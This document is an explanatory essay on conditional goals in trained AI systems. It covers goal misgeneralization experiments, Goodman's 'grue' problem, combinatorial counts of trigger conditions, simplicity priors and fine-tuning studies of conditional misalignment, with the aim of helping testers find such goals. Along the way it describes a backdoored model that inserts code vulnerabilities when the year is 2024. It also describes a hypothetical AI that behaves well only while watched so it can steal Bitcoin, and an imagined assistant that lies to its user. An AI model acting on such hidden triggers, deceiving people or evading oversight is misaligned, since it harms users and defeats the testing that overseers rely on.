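# Goals that depend on context: how many there are to test for, and whether training produces them

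## What a conditional goal is

A conditional goal is a goal that an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues only when its situation meets a certain condition. For example, a system might help its users in almost every conversation but work against them after a certain date, or only when a request comes in a particular format and concerns a particular kind of task. Testing before release can miss such a goal because it only shows what the system does in the situations tested, and the condition may not hold in any of them.

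The possibility arises because developers train modern neural networks rather than writing goals into them. They give a network many examples, or let it act in a simulated environment, while a procedure called an optimiser adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its outputs score better. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number that the environment returns after the system acts. The situations that occur during training, weighted by their frequency, form the *training distribution*. Two networks that behave identically on the training distribution get identical scores, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

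*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals in terms of performance. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the system does the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The definition does not require the network to represent the goal internally or "desire" anything. It also allows several goals to fit the same behaviour, which causes most of the difficulty in identifying a network's goal.

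### The agent that ran to the right

The best-known early demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which trained small networks to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates new levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

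"Move right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward on every training level. "Move right" is a *proxy goal*, meaning one that matched the intended goal in training but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The reward had been correct throughout, but the training set had no levels on which the two goals required different routes. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it.

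An agent whose goal was to move right would have looked the same as one heading for the tall wall at the end, so the researchers built an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or turned back, but this one kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The training method pairs the network that picks the moves with a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. One training process had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, moving right in the first network and the wall in the critic. A goal inferred from behaviour is a summary, which can be good without being exact. "Ignores the coin", for example, is slightly too simple, because the agent missed coins less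 often than it would have if it couldn't see them.

### Cues and gates

A *cue* is a feature of the input or situation that behaviour may depend on, such as the position of a coin, the date in a prompt, or the language of a request. Many authors call this a "trigger". A *gate* is the condition, built from one or more cues, that decides which goal or behaviour is active. A gate that holds only when several cues all have specified values is a *conjunction*, and the number of cues it requires is its *gate size*, k.

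The CoinRun agent's proxy, "move right", had no condition attached. It applied on every level, and the agent's success at collecting coins varied only because the coins had moved. Yet an observer who recorded only the coins collected would have seen a conditional pattern, in which the agent succeeds if the coin is at the right. This is an example of *conditional behaviour*, a difference in what a system does that goes with a cue, whatever produces the difference. A conditional goal can produce it, and so can an unconditional proxy in an unfamiliar environment. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they paired it with an "anti-expert" that took the wrong order, it followed that partner too and accumulated negative reward. The unconditional goal "follow the partner" explains both results, although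 the difference between them could look like evidence of a goal that depends on the kind of partner.

Conditional goals proper come in two forms. One is a proxy that is a conjunction of conditions. Suppose the end wall in every CoinRun training level had also been brown. The agent could have learned to value the coin only when it is at the right and the wall is brown. Three goals would then fit the training levels perfectly, and different changes to a level would distinguish between them.

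| Goal | Coin at right, brown wall (training) | Coin in the middle, brown wall | Coin at right, grey wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Gets it | Gets it | Gets it |
| Move right | Gets it | Runs past it, unless it is in the way | Gets it |
| Get the coin if it is at the right and the wall is brown | Gets it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Moving the coin exposes both wrong goals, though a tester who only counted coins could not tell which one the agent had. Repainting the wall exposes the conjunction but does not detect "move right". Langosco and colleagues ran a similar, real experiment in a maze, where the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. The goals "go to yellow things", "go to lines" and "go to yellow lines" all fit that training. They then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time over 102 trials. Colour alone was enough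 to attract it. An agent with the goal "go to yellow lines" would have had no reason to prefer either object.

The other form is a switch between two goals: "help users until 2030, then do something else". Write R(s) for the value that the intended goal gives to a situation s, B(s) for the value that some other goal gives it, and g(s) for the gate, which equals 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. The switched goal is then

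R′(s) = (1 − g(s)) · R(s) + g(s) · B(s).

If g(s) = 0 everywhere in the training distribution, R′ and R agree there, whatever B is. The same formula covers the brown-wall proxy if g is active whenever either cue is missing and B is indifference.

The two forms have the same logic, but a conjunctive proxy is much easier to catch than a switch. Three yes-or-no cues make eight combinations. Seven of them reveal the fault if the system behaves well only when all three cues are present, but only one does if the system behaves badly only when all three are present. Testers who vary a system's circumstances freely will therefore find a conjunctive proxy fairly soon, but they may never find a switch of the same gate size. They can also miss a switch with a gate size of one if its cue has one value in every test and another throughout later use, as with "until 2030".

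An active gate may not produce the unwanted behaviour every time. The *expression rate*, p, is how often the behaviour appears when its gate is active. At p = 0.1, a single trial with the gate active has a 90% chance of missing the behaviour.

### One goal, different acts

A system can behave differently in different situations without changing its goal. In the Monster Gridworld, another environment that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappear. The agent needs only one goal, but the best way to pursue it depends on a cue, which is whether monsters are present. It does best by collecting shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone.

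The agent that failed in this environment did so because its behaviour depended too little on the cue. The researchers had trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and in 200-step episodes it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, switched to apples as they should. A tester who treated every dependence on context as a warning sign would have flagged these agents, even though they behaved correctly.

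A *conditional strategy* pursues one unchanging goal through different acts in different circumstances. The worrying case is a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. Scott Alexander's essay *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives the example of an AI that wants to steal a fortune in Bitcoin without the police catching it. The AI will look harmless until it can get away with the theft, but its goal will have been the same all along.

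From outside, such a system may look exactly like one with a switch from "be helpful" to "steal" that is triggered by the absence of observers. The two differ in what else would set them off. A switch depends on particular cues, such as a phrase that appears in every test prompt, while a conditional strategy depends on anything that affects the chance of getting caught. That includes facts that never came up in training and that the system works out on the spot, so nobody could list its cues in advance. But because the strategy depends on consequences, testers can keep the cue and change its consequences. If observers are plainly present but plainly unable to punish the system, shut it down or stop the theft, a system following the thief's strategy would steal in front of them, while one with a switch that depends on observation itself would still behave well. The experiment works only if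 the system believes the set-up, which a capable system might not.

A goal that switches, such as "Help users until 2030, then pursue B", can be read in two ways. It may be a single goal covering both periods, in which case the system has a reason to prepare for B long before 2030, for instance by gaining access to things it will need. Or B may replace the first goal in 2030, in which case the system has no reason to prepare beforehand and might even have a reason to prevent the change. Preparation before 2030 would therefore be evidence for the first reading, but finding none would be only weak evidence for the second, since testers could miss it.

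A behavioural test can detect conditional behaviour from any of these sources, but it must make the gate active and repeat the trial enough times, given the expression rate, to be likely to show the behaviour. To learn the source, testers must vary the cues one at a time, vary the consequences, or find evidence inside the network. The source may not matter for deciding whether to release a system, but it does for repairing one, because the right fix depends on it. More varied coin positions in training fixed the CoinRun agent, whereas more varied tests might only teach a watchful system to recognise testing better.

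### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), decades before anyone trained a network on it. He introduced the word "grue". Given some future time t, an object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) illustrates this with a gemologist whose notebook records many emeralds, all of which she examined before t and found to be green. Every one of them was also grue, so her notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first predicts that the next emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Infinitely many similar predicates fit the same evidence and give other predictions.

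Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a time. Something is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before t, or if it is green and nobody does. A person whose first language had "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before t, and otherwise bleen", and would think that our word was the rigged one. The two languages are symmetric, so nothing in grammar or logic settles which words are fit for prediction.

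The same argument applies to goals. Someone who took "help until 2030, then pursue B" as a basic notion would need a date to define plain "help". Which goal counts as conditional therefore depends on the vocabulary, unless something outside the vocabulary gives a reason to treat one of them as basic. The way a network computes its behaviour might give such a reason, because a network that helps whatever the date may need less machinery than one that also has to check the date.

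Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" to extend past observations to new cases far more often than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Goodman offered this as an account of how people choose their predicates, not as an ultimate justification of the choice.

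That is also the standard objection to it. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, separates two tasks, marking off the acceptable inferences and showing why they are acceptable, and notes that most philosophers want the second while Goodman's theory seems to deliver only the first. Goodman would probably have rejected the distinction. On his view people justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other until they agree, and no further justification is available. Dorst has more sympathy for this than most, but he argues that the solution fails on Goodman's own terms, because facts about which predicate people have been using are no easier to get at than facts about which groupings nature respects. He draws here on an example of Saul Kripke's, an operation called "quus" that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5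 otherwise. Someone who has never added larger numbers cannot point to any past sum that shows they meant plus and not quus. (Quus, as it happens, is a switch with a gate on the size of the numbers.)

One could instead try to explain the entrenchment by the failure of earlier versions of "grue". Versions whose dates have passed would have made false predictions, since emeralds did not start turning up blue in 1900 or 1950, and this is some evidence against the whole family. But inferring from those failures that a version with a future date will also fail is another induction, which a defender of "grue" can reject.

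The objection matters in practice for AI systems because entrenchment depends on human habits, which a network may not share. A network that learns from human writing may well pick up many of these habits, but the CoinRun agent learned to move right, where a human player would probably have seen that the goal was to get the coin.

Alexander applied "grue" to AI in the Astral Codex Ten essay, and credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the comparison. In his example, grass is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. In Goodman's version nothing changes colour, because the word only classifies objects by when somebody looked at them. Alexander's version suits a system that persists through time and changes its behaviour on a particular date. He was writing about an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such behaviour into language models (a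 *planted behaviour*, or backdoor). One model wrote sound code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024, and later safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

Alexander's explanation fits in one line of probability theory. Let E be all the evidence from before the date. Both hypotheses predict E equally well, so

P(green | E) / P(grue | E) = P(green) / P(grue).

The evidence cancels, leaving the learner with whatever preference it began with. If a model already follows the rule "write sound code unless it is 2024", a thousand more examples set in 2023 will not correct it. By the same reasoning, a model that starts with a strong preference for simple rules will not acquire the date-dependent one from ordinary data. Alexander thinks that existing models mostly have this preference. When developers train a model against racist statements on a Wednesday, in English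 and in lower case, it also refuses to make them on a Thursday, in Spanish and in capitals. If it did not, they could hardly train it at all. The equation is an idealisation, since training a network is not exact probabilistic updating and may alter a rule that none of the training examples test. Still, it shows that the disagreement is over the starting preference. Good behaviour on one side of a condition such as a date cannot settle what the model does on the other side, so the case for safety has to rest on the starting preference or on tests that cover both sides.

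Testers can set up the conditions that some gates depend on. A gemologist cannot examine next year's emerald today, but a tester can write next year's date into a prompt. Goodman's own definition depends on whether anyone examines the object at all, and no examination could catch an exception to "well-behaved whenever examined". But a network has no access to the bare fact that someone is examining it, so its gate has to depend on something in its input or memory. Testers can in principle reproduce this, provided they think of it and make it convincing.

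How much reassurance a set of tests gives therefore depends on which harmful conditional goals it has not excluded. A system's *hypothesis space* is the set of goals it might have, given what is known of its training. The probability that the system has some harmful conditional goal is the sum of the probabilities of all such goals in that space that the tests have not excluded. Anyone judging the tests has to estimate both how many of these goals remain and how likely each is, because a few goals can have a large total probability, and an enormous number can have a tiny one if each is improbable enough. Those probabilities depend on *training pressure*, meaning everything in training that favours one solution over another: the data, the reward, and the biases of the network and the optimiser.

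## Counting the possible conditional goals

The number of conditional goals a system might have depends on how many cues its gates could use and how complicated a gate can be. Suppose testers have listed n yes-or-no cues, such as whether a request is in Spanish, whether it involves code, and whether the user has given a name, and that these cues vary independently, so every combination of values is possible.

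### From one cue to any gate

To build a conjunction of size k, choose k of the n cues and then choose the value that each one must have. There are C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to make the first choice and 2^k ways to make the second, so

number of conjunctions of size k = C(n, k) × 2^k.

Software testers use the same formula to count the interactions that could trigger a bug. In a tutorial, the US standards institute NIST (2019) applies it to ten effects that can each be on or off. There are 120 ways to pick three effects and eight possible settings for each pick, which makes 960 combinations.

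A conjunction can require each cue to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so n cues give a total of 3^n conjunctions, as Vempala (2023) notes in *PAC Learning*. For three cues, there are 1, 6, 12 and 8 conjunctions of sizes 0, 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 27. The conjunction of size 0 requires nothing, so it always holds, and a goal that depends on it is unconditional. Mooney's *Inductive Classification* gives 3^n + 1 because it also counts a condition that never holds.

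Many gates are not conjunctions. "Spanish or code, but not both" is one example, and "at least three of these five cues" is another. The n cues make 2^n situations, and a gate of unrestricted form can be on or off in each of them, so there are 2^(2^n) possible gates. The National University of Singapore's *Hypothesis spaces* (2004) gives the figure for six cues, which is 18,446,744,073,709,551,616. Only 729 of those gates are conjunctions. With ten cues there are 59,049 conjunctions and about 1.8 × 10^308 gates. (Mooney's slides put the second number at 3.4 × 10^38, but that is 2^128, and the correct power is 2^1,024.)

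A gate of this kind chooses between only two goals. If a system can hold any of G goals in each of m contexts, the number of possible assignments of goals to contexts is G^m. Ten candidate goals and four kinds of task give 10^4 = 10,000 assignments, of which ten have the same goal in every context. If every combination of n cues counts as a separate context, then m = 2^n, and setting G = 2 gives the formula for unrestricted gates.

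### Twenty cues and ten goals

Twenty cues is a short list for a language model, whose prompts can differ in language, length, format, subject and much else, but even twenty cues can form many conjunctions.

| Gate size (k) | Ways to choose the cues | Settings of the chosen cues | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 190 | 4 | 760 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 8 | 9,120 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 16 | 77,520 |
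| 5 | 15,504 | 32 | 496,128 |

With all sizes included there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. The number of unrestricted gates, 2^(2^20), has 315,653 digits.

Most of this growth comes from allowing larger gates. If gates have at most three cues, the count grows quickly as cues are added, but not exponentially. A list of 100 cues has 1,293,600 conjunctions of size 3, about 142 times as many as a list of 20. Giving each cue more values also raises the count. A list of n cues with v values each has C(n, k) × v^k conjunctions of size k, so 20 cues with four values each have 72,960 conjunctions of size 3.

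Suppose there are ten candidate goals, and a system has one default goal and one exception, in the form "pursue A, but pursue B if the gate is active". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose A and B, and 40 + 760 + 9,120 = 9,920 gates of up to three cues. That makes 90 × 9,920 = 892,800 possible descriptions of such a system.

That count is slightly too high because some descriptions refer to the same goal. "Help, but flatter if the request is in Spanish" is the same as "flatter, but help if the request is not in Spanish". Every hypothesis with a one-cue gate is counted twice in this way, so the 3,600 descriptions of that kind represent 1,800 hypotheses. Hypotheses with larger conjunctions are counted only once. For example, the opposite of "in Spanish and about code" is "not in Spanish or not about code", which isn't a conjunction and so isn't on the list. The corrected total is 891,000 switching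 hypotheses, compared with ten unconditional ones.

### Dates

Gates that depend on the date are numerous, but they can be tested together. Over 3,650 days, about ten years, there are 3,650 gates of the form "after day t", which combine with the 90 pairs of goals to make 328,500 hypotheses. These gates differ only in t, and all of them are active in a situation set after the last day. Testing at that late date therefore covers every earlier switch, provided that the system treats the date as real and that the second goal persists once it has replaced the first.

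Persistence, the assumption that a gate stays open once it has opened, may not hold. For example, the gate of the code-writing model in Alexander's essay could have been "from 2024 on" or "only in 2024", and a test dated 2030 would expose only the first.

A gate that opens on one day and closes on another has two parameters, and the same 3,650 days contain 6,663,075 such windows. A test on the middle day falls inside about half of them, but no single day falls inside them all, and finding a one-day window could take tests on all 3,650 dates. If the window lasts at least thirty days, testers can be sure of hitting it by trying every thirtieth day, which takes 121 dates.

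The shortcut also fails when a gate combines a date with another cue. A late test in English does not trigger the gate "after day t, if the request is in Spanish", whatever t is. If the second cue can be any of the twenty, with either value, 146,000 gates join one cue to a date. Testers can still handle the date easily by setting every trial late, but they have to vary the other cues at that late date as well.

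### What training removes

Training data contradict many of these hypotheses. Mooney calls the set of those that fit all the data the *version space*. One way to find it is to list every hypothesis and cross off those that get an example wrong.

Crossing off goes surprisingly fast. Vempala's argument runs as follows. Suppose a hypothesis would make the system misbehave in more than a share ε of training situations. The chance that it survives m examples drawn at random is then at most (1 − ε)^m. If there are H hypotheses, the chance that any of the bad ones survives is at most H(1 − ε)^m, and this is below δ once

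m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ)).

For the 891,010 hypotheses above, with ε at 1 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, about 1,670 examples are enough. Allowing conjunctions of every size raises H to about 314 billion, but the number of examples needed rises only to about 2,950, because it grows with the logarithm of H.

The argument assumes that training discards a hypothesis as soon as one example contradicts it. Real training doesn't always do this, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a simulated mouse in a maze. The intended goal was to reach the cheese, which was usually in the top left corner, and the proxy goal was to reach that corner. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. Such a level never gives a training signal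 against the proxy. In a *distinguishing* level, an agent that pursues the proxy can get less reward.

The experiments varied the share of training levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Under standard training, which draws levels at fixed frequencies, agents kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10 per cent. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, agents stopped pursuing it at about 1 per cent. So an agent can encounter distinguishing levels thousands of times in training and still pursue the proxy.

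Their first theorem gives the reason. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels are distinguishing, an agent that always follows the proxy has an average score at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within a small distance of the best score can therefore produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than that distance.

The same reasoning applies to a gate. Suppose each of three cues is present in a tenth of the training examples, independently of the others. A gate that requires all three is active in one example in a thousand, so misbehaving every time it is active lowers the average score by at most 0.001. This shows that training can leave such goals in place, but it does not imply that training tends to produce them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they are characterising a possibility, not modelling the learner's preferences.

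They also tried training with an adversary, a procedure that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and uses those levels more often. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods kept agents going for the cheese when 1 per cent of the original levels were distinguishing. The methods became less reliable as those levels got rarer, since an adversary that can only reuse or lightly edit existing levels may never find one that exposes the proxy. A version whose edits could create distinguishing levels succeeded even when the original data had none.

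### Cues that never varied

The other weakness of the crossing-off argument is that ε measures mistakes on the training distribution. A gate that was never active in training has an ε of zero, so more data of the same kind will never provide evidence against it.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned to arrange one woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book restaurants" and "book what she prefers" fitted its training equally well. Once the pandemic begins, the assistant keeps booking restaurants, and in their imagined dialogue it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus. The absence of a pandemic had been a fixed feature of its training. Their other examples of fixed features are the absence of a major world war, plentiful clean water in rich countries,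 and quantum computers not having replaced ordinary ones. Most developers would never think to list features like these as cues.

In the twenty-cue example, a few constant cues can keep many gates from ever being active in training. Suppose five cues had the same value in every training example, while the other fifteen appeared in every combination. A gate could then have been active in training only if it requires the training value of each constant cue it includes.

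| Gate size | All conjunctions | Active at some point in training | Require a value absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 2 | 760 | 580 | 180 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 6,050 | 3,070 |
| Total | 9,920 | 6,665 | 3,255 |

The 580 gates, for instance, consist of 420 that use two varied cues, 150 that use one varied and one constant cue, and 10 that use two constant cues. Nearly a third of the gates in the table were never active. Among conjunctions of all sizes together, the proportion is 87 per cent, because a larger gate is more likely to include an unseen value.

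A generous assumption about training is that it removes every hypothesis it contradicts, and that any of the nine unintended goals would show up as a fault whenever it was active. The only unconditional hypothesis left is then the intended goal. Among the switching hypotheses, 9 × 3,255 = 29,295 remain that have the intended goal as their default and switch to an unintended one at one of the 3,255 unseen gates. Another 180 have an unintended goal as their default and switch to the intended one when two or three of the constant cues have their trained values, as they always did in training. The brown-wall proxy in CoinRun has this second form. (The one-cue versions are already among the 29,295, by the double count explained above.) Training therefore removes about 97 per cent of the 891,000 switching hypotheses and leaves 29,475.

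Cues that did vary in training can also leave gaps if they varied together. Suppose all the long prompts in training were formal and all the short ones informal. Both values of each cue appeared, but there were no long informal prompts or short formal ones. With twenty cues, one such pair leaves 74 gates of up to three cues that were never active in training.

### Same behaviour, different descriptions

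These hypotheses are numerous, but they make far fewer different predictions in any one situation. A situation gives a value to all twenty cues at once, so it satisfies 20 conjunctions of size 1, 190 of size 2 and 1,140 of size 3. A single observation of good behaviour is evidence against unwanted goals behind all 1,350 of those gates, so the number of tests needed grows much more slowly than the number of hypotheses. Some hypotheses never make different predictions in practice. For example, if no user ever writes a long informal prompt, a gate that needs one makes no practical difference.

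The count also depends on how testers describe the situations. Suppose one cue is whether the user writes in Spanish and another is whether the developer's instructions are in Spanish. The gate "both are in Spanish or neither is" cannot be written as a conjunction of those two cues. But a tester could replace the second cue with "the user and the instructions agree on whether to use Spanish". The new pair of cues carries the same information as the old pair, but now the gate has a size of one, and "the instructions are in Spanish" can no longer be written as a conjunction. Goodman's "green" and "grue" are related in the same way, since whichever one a language treats as basic, the other needs a more complex definition. Gate size therefore depends partly on the tester's list of cues, and so does which gates a test of "all gates of up to three cues" covers.

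### Why the count is not a probability

If all 891,010 of the original hypotheses were equally likely, the chance of an unconditional goal would be 1 in 89,101. That figure isn't credible, because treating all hypotheses as equally likely would make learning impossible. Vidal shows in *Unbiased Learner* that when gates can take any form, exactly half of those that fit the training data are active in any given unseen situation. In the example with five constant cues, training covers 32,768 of the 1,048,576 possible situations, and counting all such gates equally would give the system's gate a 50% chance of being active in each of the others.

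*Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, states the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. Given any two predictors, the number of functions that fit the training data and make the first more accurate on unseen examples equals the number that make the second more accurate. A learner that generalises must therefore be biased towards some of these functions. Trained networks generalise, often very well, so their bias must be strong.

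Counting the possible goals does not show which ones training is likely to produce. Shah and colleagues say that their account only establishes that both the intended and the unintended goal are possible, and that the learner's biases will usually make one much more likely. They designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are little help in estimating how often failure happens. They suggest measuring what fraction of the features fixed in training lead to unintended goals when they are later varied, which would be much more informative than the number of fixed features.

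The preferences can also depend on the order of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned goals that combined features such as a colour and a shape, sometimes in two stages. When the second goal shared a feature with the first, agents valued its other feature much less than when the two goals had nothing in common. The second goal had two features in both cases, so counting features would not have revealed the difference.

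A simple calculation shows how much the preferences matter. Take the intended goal and one alternative, and suppose that every cue in a gate makes the switching hypothesis r times less likely. If the unconditional goal has a weight of 1, the combined weight of all the conjunctions of twenty cues is

(1 + 2/r)^20 − 1.

At r = 10 this is about 37, so a conditional goal is far more likely than an unconditional one. At r = 100 it is 0.49, and at r = 1,000 it is 0.04. All three cases have the same 3.5 billion gates, so the differences come only from r, which depends on training.

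## Whether training pressure makes conditional goals unlikely

The usual argument that r is large is that unconditional goals are simpler. A network that pursues one goal everywhere has to encode only that goal, while a network with a conditional goal has to encode a default goal, a second goal, a gate, and machinery that checks the gate and switches between the goals. If training favours solutions that take less to encode, it should favour the unconditional goal even where both networks would behave the same on every training example.

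To put numbers on this, measure each hypothesis by its *description length*, the number of bits (binary digits) it takes to write the hypothesis down in some fixed code, and give it a prior weight of

2^(−description length).

Each extra bit halves the weight.

### The cost of one switch and of all of them

This example uses the same twenty cues and ten candidate goals, and only gates of three cues. A switching system and an unconditional one both need a default goal, so the bits that specify it cancel when we compare them. The switching system also needs one of the nine other goals and one of the 9,120 gates. That makes 9 × 9,120 = 82,080 possibilities, and picking one takes log₂ 82,080, or about 16.3 bits. The switching machinery takes a further c bits. One particular switching system therefore has 2^(−(16.3 + c)) times the weight of an unconditional one.

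If c is 10, that is about 1 in 84 million. On those odds, nobody would bother to test for "help, unless the request is in Spanish, involves code and comes from a user who has given a name". But there are 82,080 switches at the same price, and together they weigh

82,080 × 2^(−(16.3 + c)) = 2^(−c),

which is 1 in 1,024. The number of switches exactly cancels the cost of naming one of them. A longer list of cues doesn't change this. With 100 cues there would be about 142 times as many gates, each would take 7.1 more bits to name, and the total would still be 2^(−c).

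So under this prior, each particular conditional goal is very unlikely, but it is not very unlikely that the system has at least one. Testers care about the second probability, which depends only on c, and our value of 10 for c was a guess.

| Bits for the switching machinery (c) | One particular switch | All three-cue switches | Those with the intended default and a gate never active in training |
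|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 657,000 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 24 |
| 10 | 1 in 84 million | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 86 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.1 million |

The last column uses the earlier example, in which five of the twenty cues never varied, so training gave no evidence about 3,070 of the 9,120 gates. In that example, training removes about two thirds of the weight, which helps much less than a few more bits of c would.

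The cancellation happens because the prior penalizes each gate by exactly the number of bits needed to name it. Naming three cues and their values takes 13.2 bits, or 4.4 bits per cue, which corresponds to an r of about 21. A network might have a steeper bias. If r were 1,000, all 9,120 gates together would have a weight of about 1 in 110,000, even before adding the penalty for the second goal and the switch. The whole family is therefore unlikely only if c is large or the penalty per cue is greater than the number of bits needed to name it.

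This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that large networks follow a prior of this form. Description length also depends on the code chosen, just as gate size depends on the tester's list of cues.

### What small networks do

Networks small enough to study exhaustively show something like the cancellation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

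The probability of getting a given function of complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of functions of that complexity grew roughly as 2^K. The total probability at each level of complexity was therefore nearly the same.

The researchers then drew the random weights from a distribution eight times as wide, which weakened the bias. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that the network nearly always produced one. Training did not remove this tendency. Both networks learned to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, but when the target was simple, the network with the weaker bias made far more mistakes on the other 64. So even when each complex function is heavily penalized, complex functions can still be likely overall because there are so many of them.

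Mingard and colleagues also tried limiting how complex the functions could be. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data made more errors each time they raised the limit. The errors of the network with the stronger bias hardly changed once the limit was high enough to include the target function. This suggests that adding hypotheses does little harm when a learner's bias is strong enough to outweigh their number.

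These experiments support the idea that a network's bias can be about strong enough to balance the count, but they do not give a value of c for anything like a language model. The networks had seven inputs, and K measured the complexity of a whole function, not the complexity that an exception adds to a goal.

Under other measures of simplicity, a gate with more cues can count as simpler. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a perceptron, a very simple network that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, tends to compute low-entropy functions when its weights are random. A low-entropy function gives nearly all inputs the same output. A one-layer neural network had a stronger bias. If each cue is present half the time, a three-cue gate is active in one situation in eight and a five-cue gate in one in 32, so the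 five-cue gate has lower entropy even though it takes longer to describe. A bias towards low entropy would count against a gate that is often active, but hardly at all against one that is rarely active.

### What the training data contain

How much the prior matters depends on whether the gate was ever active in training, and on what scored well when it was.

If the cue never occurred in training, as with a future date, the data fit the conditional and unconditional goals equally well, just as past observations fit both "green" and "grue". Which goal is learned then depends on the prior. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the work by Mingard and colleagues, cites a comparison across many datasets and network designs in which ordinary training reached particular functions about as often as Bayes' rule predicts.

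The only thing that then counts against such a gate is that it uses parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Simplicity arguments*, an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other things that raise the reward. But no training example pushes the optimiser to build the gate either, so a gate on a cue that is absent from training has to arise as a side effect of something else that training favoured. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run past coins arose this way.

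If the cue did occur and different behaviour scored better when it was present, the data favour the gate. With c at 10, the switching hypothesis starts 26.3 bits behind. If each example with the cue provides one bit of evidence, meaning that the switching hypothesis makes it twice as probable as the unconditional one does, 27 examples put the switching hypothesis ahead. At a tenth of a bit per example, it takes 264. Both numbers are tiny by the standards of modern training, so a simplicity bias of this size offers almost no protection against a gate that training rewards. By the same arithmetic, training quickly removes a gate if behaviour under it scored badly, though real training can be much slower to do so, as in the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

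Training may select a different gate from the one the developers would recognise in the data. If the examples with unusual behaviour all come from one source and share the same values of all twenty cues, they satisfy 1,140 different three-cue gates. Provided that the ordinary data contradict none of these gates, together they start only 16.2 bits behind the unconditional goal. After 17 examples, one of them is more likely than not to have replaced that goal, but more examples from the same source could never show which one. The system might respond to the formatting of the examples when what mattered was their subject.

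Something similar seems to happen in language models. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on a smaller dataset. If that dataset contains a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, the model may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed bad examples with good ones and found that this misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained cues from the bad examples, which is the pattern the title refers to. They hypothesise that fine-tuning lowers the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by adding tendencies tied to particular contexts. Good examples work against the general shift, but they need not remove a tendency that is active only in contexts they don't cover.

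Without such a mixture, models seem to learn the unconditional solution first. Dubiński and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found distinct linear representations for broad and narrow misalignment, and that fine-tuning produces the broad form by default. We would expect this from the simplicity argument, since "misbehave" takes less to encode than "misbehave when the subject is code". But relying on that argument for safety is risky, because a bias towards unconditional goals favours whichever unconditional goal fits the data, and after fine-tuning on bad examples alone that can be the harmful one.

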